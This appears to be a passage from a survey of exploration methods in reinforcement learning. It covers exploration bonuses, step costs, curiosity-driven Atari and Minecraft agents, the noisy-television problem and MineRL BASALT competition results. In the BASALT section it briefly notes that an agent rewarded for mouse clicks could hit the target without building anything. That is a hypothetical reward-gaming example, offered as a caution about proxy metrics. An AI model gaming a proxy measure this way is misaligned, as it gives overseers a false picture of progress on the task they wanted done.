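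*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a similar divide. Thompson sampling and K-learning both use an estimate of how uncertain the agent's values are, and they scaled well to large grids with an ensemble of 20 networks. Soft Q-learning, which adds randomness to the choice of action, did not scale well.

Bonuses on their own have had less success. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) compares its method, TDU, with RND, pseudo-counts and several other methods. Only TDU came close to the best possible result on both the ordinary Deep Sea and a version with random outcomes. Even with a large bonus, good results on Deep Sea depended on prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to the value estimates so that untried actions start with varied values.

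### Hazards and treasure in *Pitfall!*

*Pitfall!* combines hazards that subtract points with distant treasures. An agent that avoids everything scores 0. In the 2018 experiments by Burda and colleagues, PPO and an agent with a bonus based on a forward model both scored 0, while RND scored −3.

Suppose an agent must pass ten hazards to reach the first treasure, loses 1 point for each one it hits, and at first hits each one 30% of the time. It then loses 3 points on average each time it sets out. With practice it might hit only 3% of them and lose 0.3 points. But an agent trained only to maximize its score has a reason to stop setting out while it is still losing 3 points, and if it stops, it never gets that practice. To keep it setting out, an exploration bonus initially has to be worth more than 3 points.

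The bonus can also draw the agent towards hazards. Burda and colleagues saw the RND agent keep interacting with dangerous objects in *Pitfall!*, as it did with the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This could explain a score just below zero, though a difference of 3 points is too small to support much of a conclusion.

One later method, Go-Explore, got past the problem by saving promising game states and returning to them. It scored 6,945 without hand-built game knowledge. In the example, restarting after the last cleared hazard takes about 14 attempts at single hazards instead of about 35 full runs. Restoring an earlier state also restores its score, so the run that the method keeps doesn't include the points lost in failed attempts.

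Mhammedi and Cohan's GowU, which searches with many copies of the game, scored 101,972. The search trains no policy, so it cannot teach one to stand still. A copy that loses points only ranks below those still at zero, so the hazards eliminate bad runs without discouraging movement. PPO training begins later, close enough to treasure for the reward to outweigh the hazards.

Agents can score well in *Pitfall!* without restoring saved states. MEME scored 7,821 and BYOL-Hindsight about 16,211, both above the average human's 6,464. Both rely on exploration bonuses during ordinary play, so the right kind of bonus can overcome the game's penalties.

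### Why a cost on every step can help

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, but it can change how an agent explores, because the agent also compares the rewards it receives with its starting estimates.

Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal unless the algorithm was augmented. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove that penalizing the agent for each action, or changing its initial values, is enough to make the search tractable.

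Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, spell out the version with a charge:

1. Set Q(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest estimate.
3. Receive a reward of −1, and set Q(s, a) to −1 + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the new state.
4. Repeat until the agent reaches the goal.

Every action has a negative true value because the goal is at least one step away, so the starting estimate of zero is too optimistic. Once the agent tries an action, that action's estimate drops to −1 or lower, and any untried action in the same state looks better. After the agent has tried every action in an area, the estimates there keep falling until the agent leaves.

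If the only reward is +1 at the goal, the agent's value estimates stay at zero until it reaches the goal, so an agent that breaks ties at random performs a random walk until then.

Koenig and Simmons trace the algorithm through an example with six states. From state 1, the agent can only go forward. From states 2 to 5, it can go forward or return to state 1, and state 6 is the goal. Even if every tie goes the wrong way, the agent needs 21 moves. Two of these are wasted because, late in the search, both actions in state 2 have an estimate of −2, and the agent returns to state 1, which gives it no new information. A version that keeps a map takes 19 moves, and a random walk takes 46 on average. Each extra state roughly doubles the random walk's time, so with 21 states it would take about 1.6 million moves.

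The algorithm with a step cost reaches the goal in at most a constant times n³ moves, where n is the number of states. No other method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a worst case that grows more slowly with n, although a map helps in some environments. In one family of examples with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 moves, while the version with a map never needs more than 3,974. These results assume that actions have fixed results, that the agent knows which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other, which excludes death and other irreversible mistakes.

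A random walk takes longer to reach the goal when mistakes undo more progress. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares two block-stacking tasks of equal size. A wrong move removes one block from the stack in the first task and knocks down the whole stack in the second. With x blocks, a random agent needs 2x² actions on average in the first task and 3·2ˣ − 4 in the second. For 20 blocks, that is 800 actions compared with about 3.1 million. Systematic search with a penalty for each step stays within the n³ limit in both tasks.

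Deep Sea penalizes only moves to the right, which steers the learner away from the treasure. Penalizing every step would also fix this. If moving left carried the same 0.01/N penalty, each policy's return would fall by the total penalty for its left moves, and going right all the way would still be the best policy. A table-based Q-learner starting from zero would then search systematically, because each action's estimated value would drop below zero once tried and the learner would favor untried actions.

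### Constant shifts in deep reinforcement learning

Neural networks also usually start with value estimates near zero, so the reward level matters for them too. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) study this in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. If the designer adds a constant b to every reward and the rewards never stop, every action's true value rises by b/(1 − γ). Starting the network at zero is then equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and starting it at −b/(1 − γ). With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, the equivalent starting value is +50, which makes untried actions very attractive. With b = +0.5, it is −50, and the agent prefers actions it has already tried.

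This creates a problem for ordinary exploration bonuses, because they are positive. Suppose the value estimates for two actions start at zero and neither action earns task reward. The agent tries one and gets an RND bonus of 0.9. That action's estimate rises above zero while the other's stays at zero, so a greedy agent repeats the first action. The untried action would earn a larger bonus, but the agent has to take it to receive that bonus.

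The remedy is to subtract a constant so that the bonus is never positive. With a constant of 1, the familiar action earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the agent switches to the other one. Sun and colleagues tested this with DQN on Mountain Car and four MiniGrid navigation tasks, running each method ten times. They report that DQN with a standard RND bonus always did worse than DQN without one. When they subtracted 1 from the bonus, DQN with RND did better than plain DQN, and subtracting 1.5 improved it further. Even without a bonus, DQN explored better when they subtracted 0.5 from every reward.

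A positive bonus doesn't always make Q-learning fail. RND greatly raised the score of Rainbow, a Q-learning method, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Ali Taïga and colleagues gave the bonus such a small weight that it shifted rewards upward only slightly. An upward shift could still have contributed to RND's weaker results on Deep Sea, where all the methods in the TDU comparison used Q-learning.

The formula b/(1 − γ) doesn't hold when episodes can end, because a negative shift also gives the agent a reason to end them early. In Mountain Car, only reaching the goal ends an episode before the time limit, so the shift gives the agent an incentive to get there sooner. Some of the gain on tasks that end at a goal may come from this incentive rather than from better exploration.

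Sun and colleagues found that a positive shift improved learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent can't explore and so can't test an untried action it overrates. For simulated robots, they trained three value networks with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and picked one at random for each policy update. The resulting agent beat the standard one on all five tasks. They have no theory for choosing the size of the shift, so a designer has to find it by experiment.

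### When a penalty works with a bonus

A step cost can fail if the agent can get stuck. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that must avoid traps such as staircases. A step cost guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal whenever some plan can, but only without discounting.

Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step, and keeps receiving it forever if it falls down the stairs. A safe route takes 300 steps, and a shortcut takes 10 but has a 5% chance of a fall at the start. Without discounting, the total penalty for a fall is infinite, so the safe route is better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a fall is only 100. The expected penalty is then 95.1 for the safe route and 0.95 × 9.6 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.1 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. A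 novelty bonus doesn't help here, since a staircase the robot has never seen is as novel as any other unseen place.

When the agent can try again, the outcome depends on how many attempts the bonus is large enough to encourage. A count bonus shrinks with each visit and a fixed penalty doesn't, so the agent eventually abandons any route that has a penalty and no reward. This is useful in a side corridor like the earlier one, where the total bonus on the n-th trip is 3/√n. If the penalty for entering is 1, the bonus has shrunk to the same size by the ninth trip, and the agent no longer has a reason to enter even if it knows of no other reward.

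An agent on the route to the goal has to find the reward before the bonus runs out. In the Deep Sea calculation with a total penalty of 0.5, it makes about four attempts before it starts avoiding the route. Four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success if each succeeds half the time, but only about a 4% chance if each succeeds 1% of the time. At first, an agent in *Pitfall!* also has a low chance of success on each attempt, because it must learn to survive the hazards before it can reach any treasure.

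Raising β leads to more attempts everywhere. Tripling it gives the agent 36 attempts on the route to the goal instead of four, but also delays the break-even point in the side corridor from the ninth trip to the 81st. To get the first effect without the second, the designer has to move the penalty off the route to the goal, which requires knowing where that route is.

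## When seeking novelty also plays the game well

In some games, unfamiliar states lie on the way to a high score, so an agent can score well without receiving task reward. Burda and colleagues measured how common this is in their large-scale curiosity study of 2018. They trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. Outside the mazes, curiosity was the agents' only reward. They learned from screen images alone, with no score or termination signal, and the experimenters used the score only to measure how well the agents had played.

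### Scores without a task reward

The bonus was the prediction error of a forward model. On eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, the outputs of a network with fixed random weights, inverse-dynamics features, and features from a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. They trained every policy with PPO, usually on 128 copies of the game at once, and most results are averages of three runs.

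Raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The autoencoder's features did no better than the random or inverse-dynamics ones and were less stable. Burda and colleagues therefore tested only the random and inverse-dynamics features on all 48 Atari games.

In 36 of the 48 games (75%), curious agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a player that pressed buttons at random. Curious agents with random features did so in 70%. The paper also gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. Luck is a poor explanation for the 36 wins, because if each game were a fair coin toss, a result at least that good would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

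Random features did nearly as well as learned ones, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that these games are visually simple. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that had explored level 1-1 got a head start on level 1-2 with both kinds of features, but only the learned inverse-dynamics features gave it a head start on level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night.

The agent's most impressive play was also in *Super Mario Bros.* With 2,048 copies of the game running at once instead of 128, it found 11 different levels, discovered secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues compared the two set-ups by the number of network updates, but each update in the larger set-up used 16 times as much play, so the result provides little evidence of how efficiently curiosity uses experience.

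The robot tasks are harder to score. In one, the agent controlled a paddle and learned to intercept and hit two balls, and the number of bounces rose with training. In the other, a four-legged robot with eight joints learned to move in a way that looked like walking. The standard reward for this robot measures distance along a track, but a curious agent has no reason to follow the track, so the main evidence of this movement is a video.

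### *Breakout* and *Pong*

In *Breakout*, a curious agent has a reason to keep the ball in play, because a broken wall is less predictable than the full one that returns after the last life. The wall has 108 bricks. There are 108 possible patterns with one brick missing, 5,778 with two and 204,156 with three, although the ball can't reach every brick at first. Each brick also gives points, so returning the ball earns both the exploration bonus and points.

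One-player *Pong* requires much the same skill as *Breakout*, but *Breakout* gives points for returning the ball, while *Pong* gives a point only when the opponent misses. The curious agent learned to return the ball in both games. In *Pong*, Burda and colleagues found that its games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. They conclude that it was maximising bounces instead of points.

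In the two-player version, curious agents controlled both paddles, so the computer opponent's fixed strategy could not help them. The rallies eventually lasted so many steps that the emulator cycled through background colours and stopped responding. The agents had learned to rally, since neither had an incentive to make the other miss, though Burda and colleagues describe this as learning to play *Pong* without a teacher. The agents also shared part of a network, which may have made cooperation easier.

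### Level design or resets?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score well because game designers are good at guiding players. To keep players interested, designers show them new things as they make progress. If this is right, curiosity works in these games because the designers have already matched novelty to the goal.

A competing explanation is that the work is done by resets. A curious agent avoids dying because death returns it to familiar screens, and in many games a player who stays alive collects points. The two explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the game:

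| Change | If new sights lead towards progress | If resets do most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a death, the agent continues from where it died | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Each new game starts in a newly generated level | Score stays high | Score falls |
| The reset stays, but dead ends contain the most unfamiliar scenery | Score falls | Score stays high |
| The agent gets +1 per step alive and no bonus, with the termination signal on | Scores worse than a curious agent | Scores about as well |

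Burda and colleagues did not run any of these as a comparison across games. *Breakout* alone can't settle the question, because staying alive and seeing new brick patterns require the same actions.

*Super Mario Bros.* is more informative because avoiding resets doesn't explain the agent's progress. An agent could avoid a reset by standing in a safe place for as long as the level's clock allowed, so something further on must have attracted the one that found 11 levels. *Montezuma's Revenge* gives similar evidence. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. Keys and doors give points and open the way to new rooms, and in the best setting, four of five runs reached a top score of 6,700. The agents didn't keep scoring that high, because they had no incentive to repeat familiar interactions.

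Neither explanation fits the juggling robot very well, since nobody had laid out a sequence of levels for it. A simpler explanation may account for the robot's juggling and for part of the success in *Breakout* and *Pong*. Contact between moving objects is hard to predict, so a curious agent seeks it out, and many games give points for hitting things.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested whether exploration correlates with task reward. They recorded seven agents in each of three Atari games and calculated three measures of exploration from the recordings: how varied the screens were, how much the agent could have learned about the game's behaviour, and how much its actions influenced the next screen. The correlations with task reward ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in *Breakout*, 0.22 to 0.61 in *Seaquest*, and 0.00 to 0.19 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

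The last range is a problem for the level-design explanation, because finding new rooms and making progress seem to coincide in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But seven agents per game are too few for statistical significance. Matusch and colleagues also shrank every screen to 8 × 8 pixels in four shades, which may hide important differences, such as whether the agent has a key.

Another of their results supports the idea that designers cater to curious players. Across all the games, the variety of screens an agent saw correlated at 0.89 with how much those screens overlapped with the ones human players had seen, while task reward correlated at 0.67 with the same overlap. People may play these games partly to see new things, though nobody knows what instructions the recorded players were given.

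### Better than random, but how much better?

Beating a random player is a low standard, because a slight tendency to do something useful is enough, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one in the 75% figure. Burda and colleagues say some of their curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the game score, but they don't give a comparison for each game.

The table shows Matusch and colleagues' results for a few games, measured as average task reward per time step over the whole of training. ICM is a curiosity method that uses inverse-dynamics features. The fourth row is a task in the building game *Minecraft*, where the agent earns reward for collecting wood.

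| Game | Random | PPO, task reward only | ICM only | RND only | ICM and task reward | RND and task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Breakout* | 0.0071 | 0.0576 | 0.0695 | 0.0786 | 0.1302 | 0.0743 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.1546 | 0.7638 | 0.1789 | 0.1424 | 1.7379 | 1.0993 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.2163 | 1.0620 | 4.2374 |
| *Minecraft* | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | not tested | 0.0013 | not tested | 0.0011 |

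In *Breakout*, both purely curious agents earned more per step than PPO trained on the score. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the agent with ICM alone beat the random player by 16% but earned less than a quarter of what PPO did. If we only counted wins over random play, the two games would be equal successes for ICM.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO found almost no reward. The agent with RND alone did far better, and adding the task reward to RND raised the result about twentyfold. No agent did much better than random play in *Minecraft*, where the slow simulator limited training to 12 million frames instead of 100 million. Each agent has only one figure per game, which includes the early part of training, so small differences mean little.

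A curious agent sometimes does worse than a random one, as Burda and colleagues report for *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. They say this happens when the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or when the agent explores inefficiently. In *Ice Hockey*, part of the reason may be that conceding a goal changes the screen about as much as scoring one, and the bonus doesn't depend on which team scored.

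### The noisy television

Prediction error also fails as a guide when part of the environment is random. Suppose the agent can press a button that switches a television to a random channel. Even a perfect model can't predict the next picture, so the error never disappears and the agent can keep earning a bonus by pressing the button. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

Burda and colleagues put a television in their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. The agents also received the task reward for reaching the goal. The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, but with enough training some agents did learn to reach the goal consistently.

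Inverse-dynamics features offer less protection against the television than against leaves in a breeze, because the agent controls the television. A new picture shows that the agent pressed the button, so training the features to predict the agent's actions encourages them to encode the picture.

Burda and colleagues didn't see this problem in the large-scale study's games. It appeared later in their RND experiments, where sticky actions kept the forward-model agent moving back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

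A small calculation shows why this stays attractive. Suppose a quarter of the attempts to cross fail, and d is the distance between the features of the two possible outcomes. The forward model does best by predicting the weighted average, and its expected squared error can't fall below

0.25 × 0.75 × d² = 0.19d²

If the bonus for a learnable transition started at d² and faded as 1/√n, it would fall below this level on the 29th visit. From then on, the agent would get a larger bonus at the boundary than from anything it had explored as thoroughly.

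Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. The forward-model agent scored 33 on *Private Eye*, compared with 105 for PPO without a bonus. But on *Venture* it scored 1,712, while PPO scored 0. So randomness in a game's controls doesn't always ruin this kind of bonus.

### Playing near hazards

RND avoids the trap at the room boundary because it doesn't have to predict what happens next. Once its agents have collected the rewards they know how to get, they often settle into interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jump over the skull, step between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges.

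Burda and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that these moments may stay novel because they are rare. For example, an agent might spend 5 steps next to the skull, die, and need 500 steps to walk back. Its predictor would then train on 100 times as many steps from the walk as from beside the skull.

Curious agents don't always play safe. In *Breakout*, an agent reaches unfamiliar states by staying alive, so seeking novelty encourages caution. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the least familiar states are next to things that kill the player. Jumping over the same skull again and again earns no points, though the practice could help an agent get past it later.

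### Bonuses that resist randomness

RND isn't immune to every television either, because one that keeps showing new pictures supplies an endless series of unfamiliar screens. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which describes robustness to such noise as still an open problem in 2025, rewards progress in prediction instead of error or novelty. Its bonus, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), is

i = (expected log error before the latest model update) − (log error after it)

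Suppose the model's squared error for opening a door falls from 4 to 2 after an update. The bonus is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. If the error for changing the channel stays the same, the bonus is zero, however large the error. To make this comparison, the method trains a second network to predict what the old model's error would have been on average, rather than keeping the old model, because a comparison based on a single estimate could turn negative even when the agent has learned something.

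One experiment removed the original reward from Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs. Ensemble disagreement is a bonus for states where several forward models make different predictions.

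| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Curiosity with inverse-dynamics features was one of the best methods without noise and the worst of these four with noise. Adding noise hurt LPM the least, but without noise LPM explored less than two of the others. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

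The results on Atari games with task reward were similar. Two extra idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. When these actions produced noise, LPM's score on *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9%, while the score of EME, the best method on the ordinary version, fell to zero. Because the added noise is obvious and has no connection with the task, these tests are weaker evidence about games where the randomness is part of the play, as at the boundary between two rooms.

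### Open-ended worlds

Most Atari games have one main way to make progress. Crafter, a simpler, two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, lets the player gather materials, build tools, find food and fight enemies in many orders. When the player dies, it loses its tools and starts again in a newly generated world instead of a familiar map, which makes Crafter a useful contrast with *Breakout*.

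Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people and agents in a slightly easier version of the game. They showed 24 adults and 26 children what the buttons did, gave them no goal or score, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. They trained some agents for a million steps on one of two exploration bonuses, and others on a reward for staying healthy and unlocking achievements such as making a tool.

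Adults did better than the purely curious agents on all five measures of exploration, including how many achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they visited. The reward-trained agent also beat the curious ones on most measures, and it roughly matched the adults on achievements per game. That comparison favours the reward-trained agent because most of the measures count the achievements it was rewarded for. Agents needed more than 100 times as much play as people to reach similar performance, although most of the people had played video games before and many knew *Minecraft*.

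Lidayan and colleagues also found that human players with more achievements had seen a greater variety of situations and had more influence over what happened next. These players hadn't gained more information per action, perhaps because trying every action everywhere produces plenty of new information even when most of the actions do nothing. A bonus for learning about the world could therefore lead an agent to keep testing useless actions.

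A newer method, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), bases its bonus on future states instead. It trains two networks, one that encodes the current state and action and one that encodes a later state. Training moves the two codes closer together when the later state actually followed the current one and further apart when it came from somewhere else. The bonus is the distance between the codes, so the agent gets a larger bonus in places where its future is hard to predict. A television showing new random noise at each step doesn't help match a state with its future, so training doesn't push the networks to encode the noise. Mohamed and colleagues report that such noise did not affect the method's performance.

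Without any task reward, the exploration bonus tested by Mohamed and colleagues unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, than RND, ICM or the episodic bonus E3B. They compared it only with other bonuses and random play, so the experiment doesn't show how close it came to an agent trained on the achievements. They consider it an advantage that the bonus never fades to zero, but this could permanently distract an agent that also receives a task reward. They leave combining the two to future work.

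Seeking new sights can also lead an agent away from the route its designer intended. In a U-shaped maze, the same method taught a simulated human figure to jump over the wall instead of walking around it.

A designer's visual hints can make exploration more efficient. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that maps every state it has reached and returns to those with untried actions. It tries actions on the most visually striking objects first. The program significantly outperformed the leading language models of the time. This order helps only if the designers made the important objects stand out.

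## Tasks whose goal only people can identify

An agent is in a room with four buttons, and pressing any of them ends the episode. The designer wants it to press one particular button but gives it no reward, instruction or demonstration. With an exploration bonus, the agent can learn how to reach all four buttons, but nothing it observes shows which one the designer wants. If all four are equally likely, the agent presses the right one at most a quarter of the time, however good its bonus is.

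### Why a bonus can't supply a missing goal

The same reasoning covers any K tasks that differ only in their goal:

1. The tasks share their starting states, so the agent's first observation is equally likely to be this or that in every task. The agent has no other information, so it chooses its first action in the same way.
2. The tasks share their dynamics, so the same action has the same range of results. The bonus depends only on what the agent has seen and done, so it is the same too.
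3. The tasks share their termination rule, so episodes also end in the same way. Step by step, the agent learns the same things and behaves the same in all K tasks. With the same random numbers, it would take exactly the same actions.
4. Let p_k be the probability that this behaviour achieves goal k. If no episode can achieve two of the goals, then p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K ≤ 1.
5. If each goal is equally likely to be the right one, the average success rate is (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K)/K, which is at most 1/K.

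More training doesn't increase this limit, because the argument holds for training of any length. A different bonus can change which goal the agent tends to achieve, but it can't raise the average above 1/K.

The argument also gives a minimum for how much information people must provide. If they answer m yes-or-no questions, the agent can receive at most 2^m different sets of answers, so its average success across K possible goals is at most 2^m/K. With 1,024 possible goals, this limit is 0.1% with no answers, 3.1% with five, and 100% with answers to ten well-chosen questions. A demonstration can provide far more information than one answer.

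Each assumption can fail, and some failures help the agent a great deal:

| Assumption | What breaks it | Limit on average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same dynamics and observations | The designer builds the level around the goal, or makes the important objects stand out, as in ARC-AGI-3 | None |
| Same starting states | The agent starts with a bucket in one task and fence posts in another | None |
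| Same termination | Only success ends the episode, or every mistake does | None |
| No information about the goal | A researcher trains N agents and keeps the one that did best at the task | N/K |
| Equally likely goals | Designers more often choose goals that require staying alive | The probability of the likeliest goal |
| Mutually exclusive goals | One walk passes a cave, a lake and a hilltop, and any of them counts | m/K, if an episode can achieve m goals |

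"None" means only that the argument no longer applies. An agent that starts with a bucket still needs an incentive to use it as the designer wants.

Many Atari games, such as *Breakout*, break several of these assumptions and so reveal part of the goal. The organisers of the competition described next chose Minecraft partly to avoid such hints.

### Four tasks in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) defines each task by a short English description, with no reward function. The table combines MineRL's task documentation with the average length of human demonstrations, which *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports based on nearly 14,000 videos.

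| Task | Starting equipment | Time limit | Average human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a cave, without digging down from the surface | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it from a good spot | Water bucket, cobblestone, two tools | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Build a pen beside a village house, with at least two animals of one kind inside | Fence posts, gates, food to lure animals | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
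| Build a house in the style of the village, then show it from all sides | Stacks of many building materials, two tools | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

The agent ends the episode itself by pressing the escape key, and in the waterfall task its last view serves as the photograph. The goals are therefore more restrictive than they look, because an agent that passes twenty scenic places in five minutes can end the episode at only one of them.

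The starting equipment breaks an assumption of the 1/K argument, since an agent holding 64 fence posts could guess that it should build a fence. But the posts would work equally well for a pen, a barricade across the village street or a fence around a villager, so the agent still needs the description to identify the goal.

A designer can easily write a reward for part of each task. A program could give a point for pouring out the water, and an agent would soon learn to empty its bucket onto flat ground. The task also requires a "beautiful" waterfall and a "nice view", and a formula for those would have to cover every landscape the game can generate. The agent must build a house that matches its neighbours, without damaging them. Even a reward for finding a cave requires a program that can distinguish a cave from a shallow hole. In their proposal for the competition, Shah and colleagues also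 barred participants from extracting extra data from the simulator, because a designer in the real world couldn't do so.

Simple measurements are useful for monitoring training but make poor rewards. Milani and colleagues count right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed, but they warn against using such measures as training targets. People click about 180 times when building a house, and an agent rewarded for clicks could reach that number without building anything.

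### Judging agents by video

The organisers run each agent in fixed test worlds and record it. A judge reads the task description, watches two agents attempt the same task, and decides which did better or calls a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, uses these comparisons to estimate each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

To combine the four tasks, the organisers convert an agent's rating x on each task to

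(x − μ)/max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task, and then take the average. The minimum of 1 matters when all the agents are about equally bad. If σ is 0.2, a gap of 0.3 between two poor houses stays at 0.3. Dividing by 0.2 would turn it into 1.5 and might decide the competition.

The scores are relative to the other agents in the comparison, so a score of 0.7 may mean quite different things in different years.

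### The competitions of 2021 and 2022

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three, compared with −0.21 for a baseline that copied the demonstrations. A second round of judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three.

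KAIROS, in first place, combined learned parts with hand-written rules. The team trained a classifier on about 82,000 images that people had labelled as showing things such as water, animals and caves. The agent learned to navigate from the demonstrations, and a hand-designed program controlled when it switched between subtasks. It scored 2.81 on the waterfall, far ahead of everyone else, but −0.23 on the cave. The runner-up, obsidian, used only imitation learning, with a network that could remember earlier frames. That memory helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode.

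The third team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model from comparisons between clips. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so it ranked the clips by fixed rules: human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model picked the "better" clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent on it produced no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final agent. A model can reach that accuracy by recognising that people move more smoothly than agents, without learning anything about the goal, such as a waterfall.

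In 2022 the organisers also supplied VPT (Video PreTraining), a large OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing. They gave finalists up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for retraining. They put two expert players and a random agent on the leaderboard, which shows how far the submitted agents were from human performance. The scores come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

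| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| VPT copying the demonstrations | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
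| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp used VPT to walk around, image detectors to find the target, and scripts to do most of the building. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the current one and copied what the person did next. voggite improved the baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring the water.

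KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method much closer to what the organisers had hoped for, combining imitation with a reward learned from people's comparisons of the agent's videos. The agent scored slightly below the baseline, though the team won a research prize. In both years, the winning entries got much of their goal information from code people had written for these four tasks, and training on human comparisons had yet to show a benefit.

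Besides lacking the goal, the VPT baseline had a short memory. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes some of its failures on the three building tasks to this, because it prevented the baseline from carrying out long plans.

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues analyse the judges' more detailed answers, which reveal differences that a single success rate would hide. GoUp created waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. No learning agent beat the humans on any criterion. Milani and colleagues do expect a random agent to do well at causing the least harm, presumably because it accomplishes so little.

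### Minecraft agents in 2026

The most recent results on all four tasks come from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their agent, Mirror, learns the goal from videos of people doing the task and learns the controls by playing:

1. A video model, which has trained on human play, generates a short clip of what should happen next from the agent's current position.
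2. A second model guesses which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. The agent adds some random noise and acts.
3. The second model trains on what actually happened. Even a failed attempt is a correct example of what those keys do.
4. The video model makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

The second model started with no knowledge of the controls and trained for only five hours of game time. Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with entries from 2022 and with several models that take a written instruction and output actions, including JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, both from 2025:

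| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror, human videos only | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Mirror nearly matches people at finding caves, but no learning-based agent completed a pen or a house. GoUp's successes on the three building tasks came from pre-programmed actions. Each task had 11 test worlds, so one world accounts for 9 percentage points, and Mirror's lead over UniTeam on the cave task is two worlds.

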